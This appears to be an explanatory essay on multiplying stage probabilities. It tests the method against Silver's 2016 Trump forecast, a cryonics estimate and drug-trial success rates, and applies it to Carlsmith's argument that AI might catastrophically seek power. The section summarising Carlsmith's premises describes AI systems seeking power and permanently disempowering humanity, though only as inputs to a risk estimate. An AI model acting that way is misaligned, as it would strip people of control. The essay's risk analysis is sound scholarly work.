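# Can the stages in arguments about AI catastrophe and AI takeoff be multiplied? A test against drug development data

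## What multiplying stage probabilities requires

To make a multistage estimate, a forecaster splits an outcome into stages, gives each stage a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Forecasters often use this method for events that have never happened, and some well-known estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster requires three things to go wrong and gives each a probability of 50%. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Critics think such estimates tend to be far too low. Defenders reply that the multiplication follows from the laws of probability.

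The 12.5% figure is right only if the disaster happens whenever all three stages happen, and never otherwise. If it can also happen without one of the stages, 12.5% is only a lower bound. The second 50% must also be the chance of stage two given that stage one has happened, and the third must be the chance of stage three given that stages one and two have happened.

If a forecaster gives each of three stages a 50% chance without assuming that the earlier stages happened, the product of those numbers, 12.5%, could be badly off. The probability that all three happen could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if a single coin toss decides all three, and 0 if two of them exclude each other.

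### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B for someone who knows that A has happened. Formally, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. The unconditional probability, P(B), is the probability of B without any assumption about A.

Multiplying both sides of that definition by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step with a third event, C, gives the chain rule:

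P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same step extends it to any number of stages. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the stages are unrelated.

Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B given A) = P(B). A forecaster can then multiply either conditional or unconditional probabilities and get the same result. In a longer chain, the probability of each stage has to be unaffected by everything that came before it.

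The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a deck of cards without replacement is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725. The draws are not independent, because each ace drawn leaves fewer in the deck, but the chain rule still gives the right answer because each fraction is conditional on the earlier draws being aces. The unconditional probability of an ace is 1/13 on every draw, even the fourth if the first three cards are unseen. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 1 in 28,561, which is more than nine times the correct probability.

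Critics of multistage estimates worry about the opposite error. Suppose stage one has a 50% chance, and stage two has an 80% chance if stage one happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. The unconditional probability of stage two is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. If stage three has a 90% chance when both earlier stages happened and about a 23% chance otherwise, its unconditional probability is also 50%. A forecaster who judges each stage by itself will correctly give each one 50%, but multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. The true probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%.

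A forecaster can get the right answer by multiplying the stages' unconditional probabilities only if the stages are independent or their dependences happen to cancel out. Otherwise, the forecaster needs the conditional probabilities that the chain rule uses. Mathematics can't settle whether people can supply those, because that depends on how people judge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and giving them probabilities that are too low. He puts conditioning first among the remedies. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he tells forecasters to assume at each later stage that "the world was such that every prior stage went through". This is hard because someone who thinks a stage unlikely has to picture a world where it happened anyway, and then work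 out what else they must have been wrong about.

### AI catastrophe and takeoff

"AI catastrophe" here means AI causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Usage varies a lot. People in the field often call their probability of such an outcome "P(doom)", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) follows the philosopher Toby Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, even if humanity survives.

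The choice of definition can change the estimate severalfold. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, but only a 6% chance of extinction (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, especially by speeding up AI research. Its speed matters to the risk of catastrophe because, as Carlsmith argues, a faster takeoff leaves less time to learn from smaller failures and correct them.

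Arguments about AI catastrophe and AI takeoff come in stages largely because there are no past cases to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that other risk assessments can draw on historical data, while estimates for AI rest on theory and expert judgement. A forecaster can still break the problem into parts for which there is some evidence, such as the state of the engineering or what companies stand to earn. But splitting the problem doesn't create data. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its probability of doom from four components and concedes that it can offer only "rough numerical guesses" for them.

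Carlsmith's report is the standard example of an argument in stages. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
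4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause damage of, say, more than a trillion dollars.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first is explicitly conditional on all the earlier ones being true. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a probability of 65%, for example, and explains that it "goes up a lot" given premises 2 and 3. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022. Carlsmith grants that the total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might deploy a power-seeking system by accident, even if deploying it didn't look attractive.

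Carlsmith also has doubts about the method, because forecasters may fail to imagine properly how they would update if the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. But Carlsmith also thinks that judging the conclusion in one go can hide how many separate things have to be true.

### Three things called correlation

People in this debate use the word "correlated" for three different things.

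- **Dependence between the events.** A government too weak to stop a company from deploying a dangerous AI system is probably also too weak to shut that system down.
- **Shared error in one forecaster's estimates.** Someone who underrates the pace of AI progress will set several stages too low at once.
- **Differences in outlook between forecasters.** People who think AI will be hard to control also tend to think it will be hard to stop, and their more relaxed colleagues give low numbers to both.

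The conditional probabilities should account for any dependence between the events. A forecaster who gets these probabilities right doesn't need to correct for dependence again.

Shared error is harder to see, and nuclear engineers have worked out its effects in most detail. Reactor safety studies multiply the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other parts to find the chance of an accident. Engineers often estimate the failure rates of identical parts from the same data, so if the estimate for one valve is wrong, the estimates for all the others are wrong too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation" in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty in these studies, and warns that a calculation that ignores it will underestimate the average risk.

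In the three-stage example, suppose that the stages don't influence each other, and that the forecaster knows they all have the same probability but considers 20% and 80% equally likely. The best estimate for each stage is then 50%. The probability that all three happen is 0.8% if the true figure is 20%, and 51.2% if it is 80%. The average of those is 26%, more than double the 12.5% from multiplying the best estimates. In general, the average of the product of two uncertain probabilities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

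The chain rule still works here, provided that the forecaster conditions each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened. If stage one happens, the 80% figure becomes four times as likely as the 20% one, which raises the probability of stage two to 68%. If stage two happens as well, the probability of stage three rises to about 76%. The product of 50%, 68% and 76% is 26% again. So from the forecaster's point of view, the stages depend on each other even though none of them causes another, because each one is evidence about the same unknown figure.

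It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, distinguishes shared data from common-cause failures, in which the parts actually break together. Choi reports that earlier analyses found shared data made very little difference to the totals for whole reactors. Many different kinds of failure contribute to those totals, and engineers can replace some of the shared data with records from the plant itself. A six-premise argument by one forecaster has neither feature, so I expect the effect to be larger there. Wilson and Hunt (2000) made a stronger claim than Choi, that the standard correction makes failures look too frequent. They also complained that risk analysts misunderstand "correlated" data, and stressed that drawing two estimates from a common source is not the same as statistical correlation.

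The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher risks for AI also gave higher risks, on average, for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A pandemic and a nuclear war are not stages of an AI takeover, so this pattern probably reflects differences in the forecasters' outlooks more than any link between the events. These differences also persisted. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-range questions.

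A correlation of this sort affects the result of combining several people's forecasts, but it isn't evidence that one stage makes the next more likely. If one person gives 20% to each of three stages and another gives 80%, averaging stage by stage and then multiplying gives 12.5%. Multiplying each person's own numbers first and then averaging gives 26%. The arithmetic is the same as for the single uncertain forecaster, except that the two sets of numbers now come from different people.

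### Drug development as a comparison

Drug development is a good field for testing how multiplication works in practice, because its stages have played out many times. Each new drug passes through a fixed series of clinical phases and then a regulator's decision, so nobody draws the stage boundaries to suit an argument. Commercial databases record how far each of thousands of programmes got. A 12.5% chance of approval means that about 125 out of 1,000 programmes should end in approval, and anyone with the data can count them.

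The success rates for each phase are conditional probabilities. Normally only drugs that pass one phase enter the next, so the Phase II success rate is the share of Phase I survivors that pass Phase II. Measuring the unconditional rate would require companies to run Phase II trials on drugs that had failed Phase I, which they have little reason to do.

Drug development records are useful for studying dependence between events and the errors that come from combining rates from different groups of drugs. They don't help determine whether people can estimate conditional probabilities, because the success rate for each trial phase is already based only on drugs that reached that phase. A forecaster thinking about AI has to imagine that the earlier stages have happened, and evidence about how well people do this has to come from experiments on human judgement.

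The other big difference is that AI has only one history. If a forecaster says 5% and no catastrophe happens, we learn very little about whether 5% was a better estimate than 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimating a risk from past frequencies requires a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that are similar enough to count, and that extinction from AI has none. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but not to making them as academic work.

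In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to find suitable reference classes anyway. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, they give a starting probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and drug records can't narrow that range.

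## How a product of stages can mislead: the theory and the dispute

The best-known multistage estimate to go wrong is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Trump led the polls in August 2015, but Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, argued in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that he would probably lose. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the explainer website Arbital, lists the stages as the crowded early months, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop Trump. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

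By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, which implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Yudkowsky noted at the time, in an essay on the multiple-stage fallacy, that Trump's chance was 74% in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Trump won the nomination that summer.

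### Which of the two forecasts was wrong?

The comparison with the market is slightly unfair to Silver, because his 50% for the fifth stage covered the whole contest for delegates, and by 16 March Trump already had 621 of the 1,237 he needed (Fortune, 2016). But the timing doesn't justify the 25%. According to HuffPost, the markets had Trump at about 81% at the end of February, when most of the delegate contest was still to come. Prices varied a lot, but they stayed well above 25% even when Trump fell from 67% to 44% on PredictIt in the week to 1 April, a drop reported in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016).

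The original 2% is harder to fault, because unlikely things do happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low number in August 2015 "might not have been crazy". By the chain rule, someone defending both 2% in August and 74% in March would have to believe that the chance of passing the first four stages was 2/74, or 2.7%, which is about 40% per stage. They would also have to believe that the last two stages were easy, at about 86% each. Silver seems to have thought the later stages were harder. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he updated his article in December 2015 to say that Trump's most difficult hurdles were still ahead.

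Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, thought Silver was too slow to change his mind. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, complained that FiveThirtyEight backed away from the six stages "gradually and grudgingly", and suspected that dislike of Trump was the reason. But giving Trump a 50% chance at each of the six stages could explain the slowness by itself. Each success would only double his overall chances, to 3% after one stage, 6% after two and 12.5% after three. About six months before the race ended, Silver put the odds above zero but considerably below 20%, which is consistent with those figures.

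Silver later suggested that he should have started at 10 to 12%. A reader's comment on *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) traces this range to six or eight earlier candidates whom Silver thought comparable, all of whom lost. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives 1 in 10 after eight losses and 1 in 8 after six. Wang was unimpressed and asked whether Silver would have published any revision if Trump had lost. Still, the change to the stages would have been modest, since six stages at 69% each come to 11%.

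Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems, think that even the first forecast was incoherent. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (2016), they point out that the race had 17 candidates, who all faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be 34%, but it should be 100% because one of them had to win. This objection works only if every candidate had the same 50% chance at each stage. Silver could reply that Trump's rivals had better odds at each stage, since 98% shared among 16 people is about 6% each. But the check is still useful, because a forecaster who lists the hurdles for one candidate should be able to do the same for the others and end up with probabilities that add to 100%.

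### Stages with a common cause

Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to criticize multistage estimates in general. He argued that forecasters don't adjust their probabilities for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones succeeded, and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome. He also argued that they give too many stages a probability near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look improbable.

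Yudkowsky puts the most emphasis on the charge about updating. He argues that Silver judged the spring primaries as they looked in August, when Silver expected Trump to fade, rather than as they would look after Trump had beaten everyone's expectations for months. He adds that knowing to make this adjustment isn't enough, because people learn much less from an imagined surprise than from a real one.

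A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post gave an example from cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The commenter reckoned that one published estimate implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big, successful business, that would also improve the odds of nearly every later step. The commenter doubted that anyone could look for such reasons at each of the estimate's roughly 30 steps and adjust the numbers properly.

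A simple model shows how much a hidden reason can matter. Take 1,000 drug candidates that face three tests. Half are sound, and pass any test 80% of the time. The other half are unsound, and pass 20% of the time. Nobody can tell which is which, and passing one test has no effect on the next. If all 1,000 took any one of the tests, 50% would pass. A forecaster who multiplies three of those rates expects 12.5%, or 125 candidates, to get through. But when only the survivors of each test go on to the next, this happens:

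| | Sound | Unsound | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | |
| After test one | 400 | 100 | 500 | 50% |
| After test two | 320 | 20 | 340 | 68% |
| After test three | 256 | 4 | 260 | 76.5% |

The true rate is 26%, more than twice the forecast. The pass rate climbs from 50% to 68% to 76.5% because each test weeds out unsound candidates, which make up half the field at the start but only 6% of those that reach the third test. Multiplying these three conditional rates gives the correct 26%. The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier forecaster who couldn't tell whether every stage had a 20% or an 80% chance.

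How far the simple product falls short depends on the number of stages and how much the two groups differ. In every row below, each stage by itself has a 50% pass rate.

| Stages | Product of the 50% rates | True rate if the groups pass 40% and 60% of the time | True rate if they pass 20% and 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 34% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 13% |
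| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The product is too low by a factor of 55 with ten stages and very different groups, but nearly right with three stages and similar groups. So a critic who says that the stages share a cause also has to argue that the cause makes a large difference to each stage.

The row for six stages fits Silver's case rather well. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. Each stage taken alone then has a 50% chance, but the chance of passing all six is 13%, close to Silver's revised figure. Once Trump has passed four stages, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 64%, much nearer to the market's 74% than to the 25% from multiplying two 50% chances. I chose the 20% and 80% for convenience, so the fit isn't evidence that the model is right. But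 it shows that a forecaster can reasonably start with a low estimate and end with a high one without changing the model.

Rachel Bitecofer and Sam Epstein made a similar mistake in forecasting the 2020 presidential election. They estimated Trump's chances state by state, multiplied them, and got a 0.5% chance of re-election. The Washington Examiner's *Election experts say Trump is 99.5% likely to lose* objected that results in different states are correlated. A national comeback would help Trump in all of them, and the polls could underestimate him in many states at once, as they had in 2016, when pollsters reached too few voters without college degrees and didn't correct for it. Trump lost, but that is only weak evidence for the 0.5% figure, because he would probably also have lost if his true chance had been 10%.

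### The covariance formula

To derive the general rule behind these examples, let X be a candidate's chance of passing stage one and Y its chance of passing stage two. Both vary across candidates, with averages E[X] and E[Y]. If the stages don't influence each other for any given candidate, that candidate passes both with probability XY, and the share of all candidates that pass both is the average of XY, or E[XY].

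Covariance has an exact definition:

Cov(X,Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] − E[X]E[Y] + E[X]E[Y]. The last two terms cancel. Moving the remaining product to the other side leaves:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

In the drug example, sound candidates have pass rates 0.3 above the average at both stages, and unsound ones have pass rates 0.3 below it. The product of the two deviations is 0.09 for both groups, so the covariance is 0.09. Adding that to 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.34, which matches the 340 candidates left after test two.

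With three stages, the covariance of each pair is multiplied by the average of the remaining stage. A further term, for lopsidedness, is zero here because the two groups are equally large and equally far from the average. The total is 0.125 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.26.

The formula also covers a forecaster who is unsure of the stage probabilities, with X and Y standing for the values they might have.

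When the covariance is unknown, as it often is, the rates for the separate stages put only wide limits on the chance of passing all of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of combined agents, gives those limits. The chance can be as high as the lowest single rate and as low as 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that is negative. For six stages, the lower limit is zero whenever the average rate is 83% or less. Six unconditional rates of 50% are therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 50%, and Silver's 2% is the value if the stages are independent.

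### When success makes the next stage harder

Covariance can also be negative, and then the simple product is too high, as it was for the four aces drawn from a deck. A small change to the drug example has the same effect. Suppose half the candidates are strong medicines with bad side effects, which pass a test of effectiveness 80% of the time and a test of safety 20% of the time. The other half are mild and harmless, with the two rates swapped. Each test alone still has a 50% pass rate, so the simple product is 25%. But candidates of either kind pass both tests only 16% of the time, so the covariance is now −0.09. Of the 500 candidates that pass the first test, 400 are strong medicines, which usually fail the second, so the pass rate on the second test drops to 32%.

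The statistician Peter Bruce, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, notes that success at one stage of a political campaign can raise or lower the odds of success at the next. A front-runner gains money and attention, but also gives rivals a reason to unite.

Both effects are possible in arguments about AI as well. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that power-seeking systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Such damage would suggest that AI is hard to control, which would make the fifth premise, a complete loss of human power, more likely. It might also frighten governments into shutting the systems down, which would make the fifth premise less likely. Critics of multistage estimates usually discuss only the first effect. I don't think anyone can tell from probability theory which effect is larger.

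### Other routes and middling numbers

The product of the stages leaves out routes that skip one of them. Yudkowsky thought that such routes didn't matter much in Silver's forecast.

Prediction market prices suggest that other routes to the nomination could have mattered a good deal. After Trump lost Wisconsin in early April, PredictWise, a website that combines prices from several markets, put his chances of being nominated at about 50%. Good Authority's *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016) divides this into three parts: an 18% chance of reaching 1,237 pledged delegates, which would have won him the nomination automatically, a 7% chance of winning on the convention's first ballot with the help of unpledged delegates, and a 23% chance of winning on a later ballot. Someone who defined stage five as reaching 1,237 pledged delegates, and treated it as essential,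 would have missed more than half of his chances of being nominated.

Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Arbital counts this as a neglected alternative, since the sixth stage never really took place. It could equally be a failure to condition. Given a clear majority of delegates, his chance of surviving the endgame was close to 100%, and a forecaster who had pictured that majority would have estimated much more than 50%.

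The complaint about middling numbers is separate from both of these. Suppose a forecaster conditions perfectly and includes every route, but thinks any probability above 80% is overconfident. Ten stages at 80% multiply to 10.7%. If the true conditional probability of each stage is 95%, the outcome has a 60% chance, and if it is 99%, a 90% chance. Even a 50% chance overall requires an average of about 93% per stage.

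Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned to distrust high probabilities. He splits the market's 74% into roughly 90% for collecting the delegates and 80% for winning the convention, and says these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

But a reluctance to use extreme numbers can also push an estimate up. Suppose nine of the ten stages have a true probability of 99% and the tenth has a true probability of 1%. The outcome then has a 0.9% chance. A forecaster who stays between 20% and 80% will give the nine easy stages 80% and the hard one 20%, and arrive at 2.7%, three times too high. So the charge depends on the stages really being likely, because middling numbers overstate the probability of a stage that is close to impossible. Experiments can test whether people actually stay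 near the middle, and whether they do so more when someone splits a question into parts.

Yudkowsky also warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Bruce similarly complains that Silver could as easily have chosen four stages or seven. Splitting a stage doesn't change the overall estimate if the forecaster raises the probabilities to match. For example, a stage with a 50% probability can be split into two stages of about 71% each. If the forecaster gives each of them 50% instead, the overall estimate falls by half for no reason.

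### What defenders say

Defenders of multistage estimates argue that the chain rule is true, so if the answer is wrong, either one of the conditional probabilities was wrong or the stages didn't cover every route, and the critic should say which. That seems right to me, and most of Yudkowsky's essay is consistent with it. But he goes further in his conclusion, saying that he has never used this style of reasoning and advising others not to use it either. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology" because even Silver couldn't make it work, but one bad forecast by a good forecaster is weak evidence for that.

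Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum disliked the name for this reason. One commenter asked whether the fallacy is to break an event into stages at all, or to make the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky describes. A critic can use the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to dismiss an estimate just by counting its stages. Another commenter relayed the memories of a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The participant said that the top forecasters there used the method "all the time", and didn't recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is only one person's memory, but it is some evidence that skilled people can use the method without going badly wrong.

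The fullest reply came from Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In his post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers the charges one at a time. He had listed the ways cryonics could fail and estimated the probability of each, assuming that none of the earlier failures had happened. For instance, when he estimated the chance that the cryonics organisation would go out of business, he assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that simulating a person would cost too much, because a world that had avoided the earlier failures would probably have very cheap computers.

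Kaufman found no other route that was likely to work. Doctors might revive the frozen body itself, instead of scanning the brain and running a copy on a computer. But the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are toxic, and he put the chance of success below 0.1%. He thought the other suggestions he had seen were even less likely. He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

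I find this convincing as a defence against the charge that Kaufman multiplied the wrong kind of probability, but less convincing on whether he updated enough. He agrees that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean, and he calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman argues more broadly that two examples can't show whether the method tends to help or hurt. He gives sales as a case where it helps. Companies routinely estimate what share of people will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step toward a purchase, and Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate directly. But as with drug trials, the inputs don't have to be imagined, because a company can usually measure those rates, or rates for something similar, on past customers.

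### Is correlation the main problem?

Aron T's *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) sides with Yudkowsky but argues that people worry too much about alternative routes and too little about correlation. In Aron T's view, most routes to an AI takeover require nearly all of Carlsmith's premises, so ignoring the other routes makes little difference. Aron T allows one exception, the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, because many individually well-behaved systems might still go wrong together.

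The larger error, according to Aron T, is that forecasters underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated, even when they try to condition each stage on the earlier ones. A forecaster's views on different stages come from the same few general beliefs. For example, someone who thinks companies rarely resist strong incentives will expect them both to build powerful AI and to deploy it carelessly. If this person had to imagine that an early stage turned out differently than they expected, they could easily change their mind about that stage without revising the general belief.

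Forecasters usually estimate the chance of an AI takeover because somebody else thinks it likely. If the early stages happen, that is evidence for the other person's whole outlook. Aron T compares this to a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even with a new, unrelated reason for the trade.

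How much a forecaster should raise the chance of later stages after early successes depends on how far apart the possible outlooks are. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to one outlook that puts every stage at 60% and another that puts every stage at 80%. The first stage then has a 70% chance. After three successes, the forecaster should put 70% of the weight on the 80% outlook, which raises the chance of the fourth stage only to 74%. The correct probability of passing all six stages is 15%, while multiplying 70% by itself for six stages gives 12%. With outlooks of 20% and 80%, the correct probability is eight times the result of multiplying the 50% averages.

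Aron T supports the argument with a theorem about "logical inductors", idealised reasoners that learn to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose a simple procedure produces a long series of statements. If the reasoner assumes that all the statements so far are true, its probability for the next one approaches 100% as the series grows, even if the statements don't logically depend on each other. This shows that it can be rational to trust a source with an unbroken record without knowing how it works. But the theorem only covers the long run, so it doesn't establish how much trust is justified after five or six stages.

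So I accept Aron T's ranking for long lists of stages and sharply opposed outlooks. With short lists or narrowly defined stages, other routes can matter more. Based on market prices from April 2016, they raised Trump's chances from 18% to nearly 50%. Aron T also admits to seeing no good evidence that multistage estimates come out too low in practice. The post's table of correlations among reviewers of Carlsmith's report is only an illustration, and Aron T says it deserves almost no trust.

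### Adding up too many routes

The opposite mistake is to list many ways in which something could happen and conclude that it must be likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten routes to a disaster and won't give any of them less than a 20% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the true figure for each route is 2%, the chance is 18%. The arithmetic is the same as for the forecaster who wouldn't go above 80%, but here the numbers being multiplied are the chances of avoiding each route.

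Common causes also have the opposite effect here. If each of the ten routes has a 20% chance of being open, but a single fact decides whether all of them are open or none are, the chance of disaster is 20%, not the 89% obtained by assuming independence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes the equivalent point about a chain that breaks if any one part fails. When the parts tend to succeed or fail together, a calculation that assumes independence overstates the risk of a break. Adding the probabilities is worse, because it counts a case twice whenever two routes are open at once, and ten routes at 20% would add up to 200%.

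People who argue this way don't always calculate the total probability. They may just call the case for disaster "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave the reader to assume that the total is high. An argument like that is harder to check than one with numbers.

Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows how closely the two mistakes are related. His list of ways to fail was also a list of stages that a successful revival had to pass. The first version had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. After other people went through the list with him, he became more confident that it was complete and removed most of that 75%.

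## Drug trials: do the measured stage rates multiply to the approval rate?

Silver and Kaufman had to guess the chance of getting through each of their stages. Researchers can count how many drugs get through each stage of trials, which lets them check whether the stage rates multiply to the share of drugs that reach the market. The answer depends on how they count.

### What each phase tests and who decides

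The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its patient guide, *Step 3*, describes the three phases of human testing that normally come before that decision. Phase I involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers use this phase to learn how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what side effects the drug causes.

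In Phase II, up to several hundred people with the disease take the drug. Researchers look for further side effects and for signs that the drug works, but trials of this size are usually too small to prove a benefit. Phase III trials are meant to do that, and involve 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Because they are larger and longer, they are also more likely to reveal rare side effects.

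After each phase, the company decides whether to continue. The FDA can put planned trials on hold, but it rarely does. If Phase III goes well, the company can apply for approval, and the FDA decides whether to grant it.

The phase transition rate, the share of programmes in one phase that advance to the next, depends on business decisions as well as medical results. A company may drop a drug that did well in its trial if a rival already sells a better one. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) names weak market prospects as a leading reason for stopping development.

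### Four rates and their product

Some of the most widely used success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade association. BIO (2021) found that a drug in Phase I between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9% chance of eventually being approved for sale. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) lists the four rates behind that figure. They cover 9,704 programmes at 1,779 companies, where a programme is one drug for one disease.

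Chancellor repeated the calculation for 2014 to 2023, using 10,954 programmes from the same database, Biomedtracker. The table shows what both sets of rates imply for 1,000 programmes entering Phase I.

| | BIO rate, 2011–2020 | Programmes left | Citeline rate, 2014–2023 | Programmes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 52.0% | 520 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II to Phase III | 28.9% | 150 | 28.0% | 132 |
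| Phase III to application | 57.8% | 87 | 55.0% | 73 |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 79 | 91.8% | 67 |

The four BIO rates multiply to 7.9%, and the four from Citeline, the company behind Biomedtracker, multiply to 6.7%. Each rate is already conditional, because it covers only programmes that had reached that phase. It therefore reflects how a company's earlier decisions change the mix of drugs, which *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* describes as a selection process.

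Readers can easily lose track of which programmes a rate refers to. The FDA's guide gives rough figures of 70% for Phase I, 33% for Phase II and 25 to 30% for Phase III, which multiply to about 6 or 7%. The Florida Department of Health's factsheet *Drug Approval* also gives 25 to 30%, but as the share of all drugs starting Phase I that reach the market. That is about four times the share the FDA's rates imply.

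### A product made from different generations of drugs

BIO gets its 7.9% by multiplying the four rates, so the match in the table can't show that multiplication works. Testing that would mean following the same programmes from Phase I until they are approved or dropped. BIO puts the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years, which is longer than the period it studied.

Most drugs approved in the early 2010s had therefore entered Phase I before 2011, and many that entered it in the late 2010s were still in trials in 2020. The 7.9% combines Phase I results from newer drugs with Phase III results from older ones. Demographers similarly calculate life expectancy from this year's death rates at every age, instead of tracking people born this year throughout their lives.

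The method works well as long as the phases stay the same, but Phase I has changed a lot. Chancellor reports that its success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Companies used to treat Phase I mainly as a safety test on healthy volunteers. Now they more often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials.

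A change like this can make the product too low for several years. Suppose 75% of drugs pass Phase I and 28% of those pass Phase II, so 21% get through both. Companies then make Phase I stricter, which stops many drugs that would have failed in Phase II. Only 40% now pass Phase I, but 52.5% of those pass Phase II, so the share that gets through both is still 21%. Until those drugs finish Phase II, however, the Phase II rate comes from drugs that passed the old, easier Phase I. Multiplying the rates from a single year then combines the new 40% with the old 28% and gives 11%.

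A shift in failures from Phase II to Phase I probably isn't the main reason the likelihood of approval has fallen. Successive studies using Biomedtracker data estimated that likelihood at 10.4%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 6.7%. If companies had only shifted failures to Phase I, Phase II success rates should have risen by now. Chancellor found that success rates had also fallen in Phases II and III, and suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs and face more competition.

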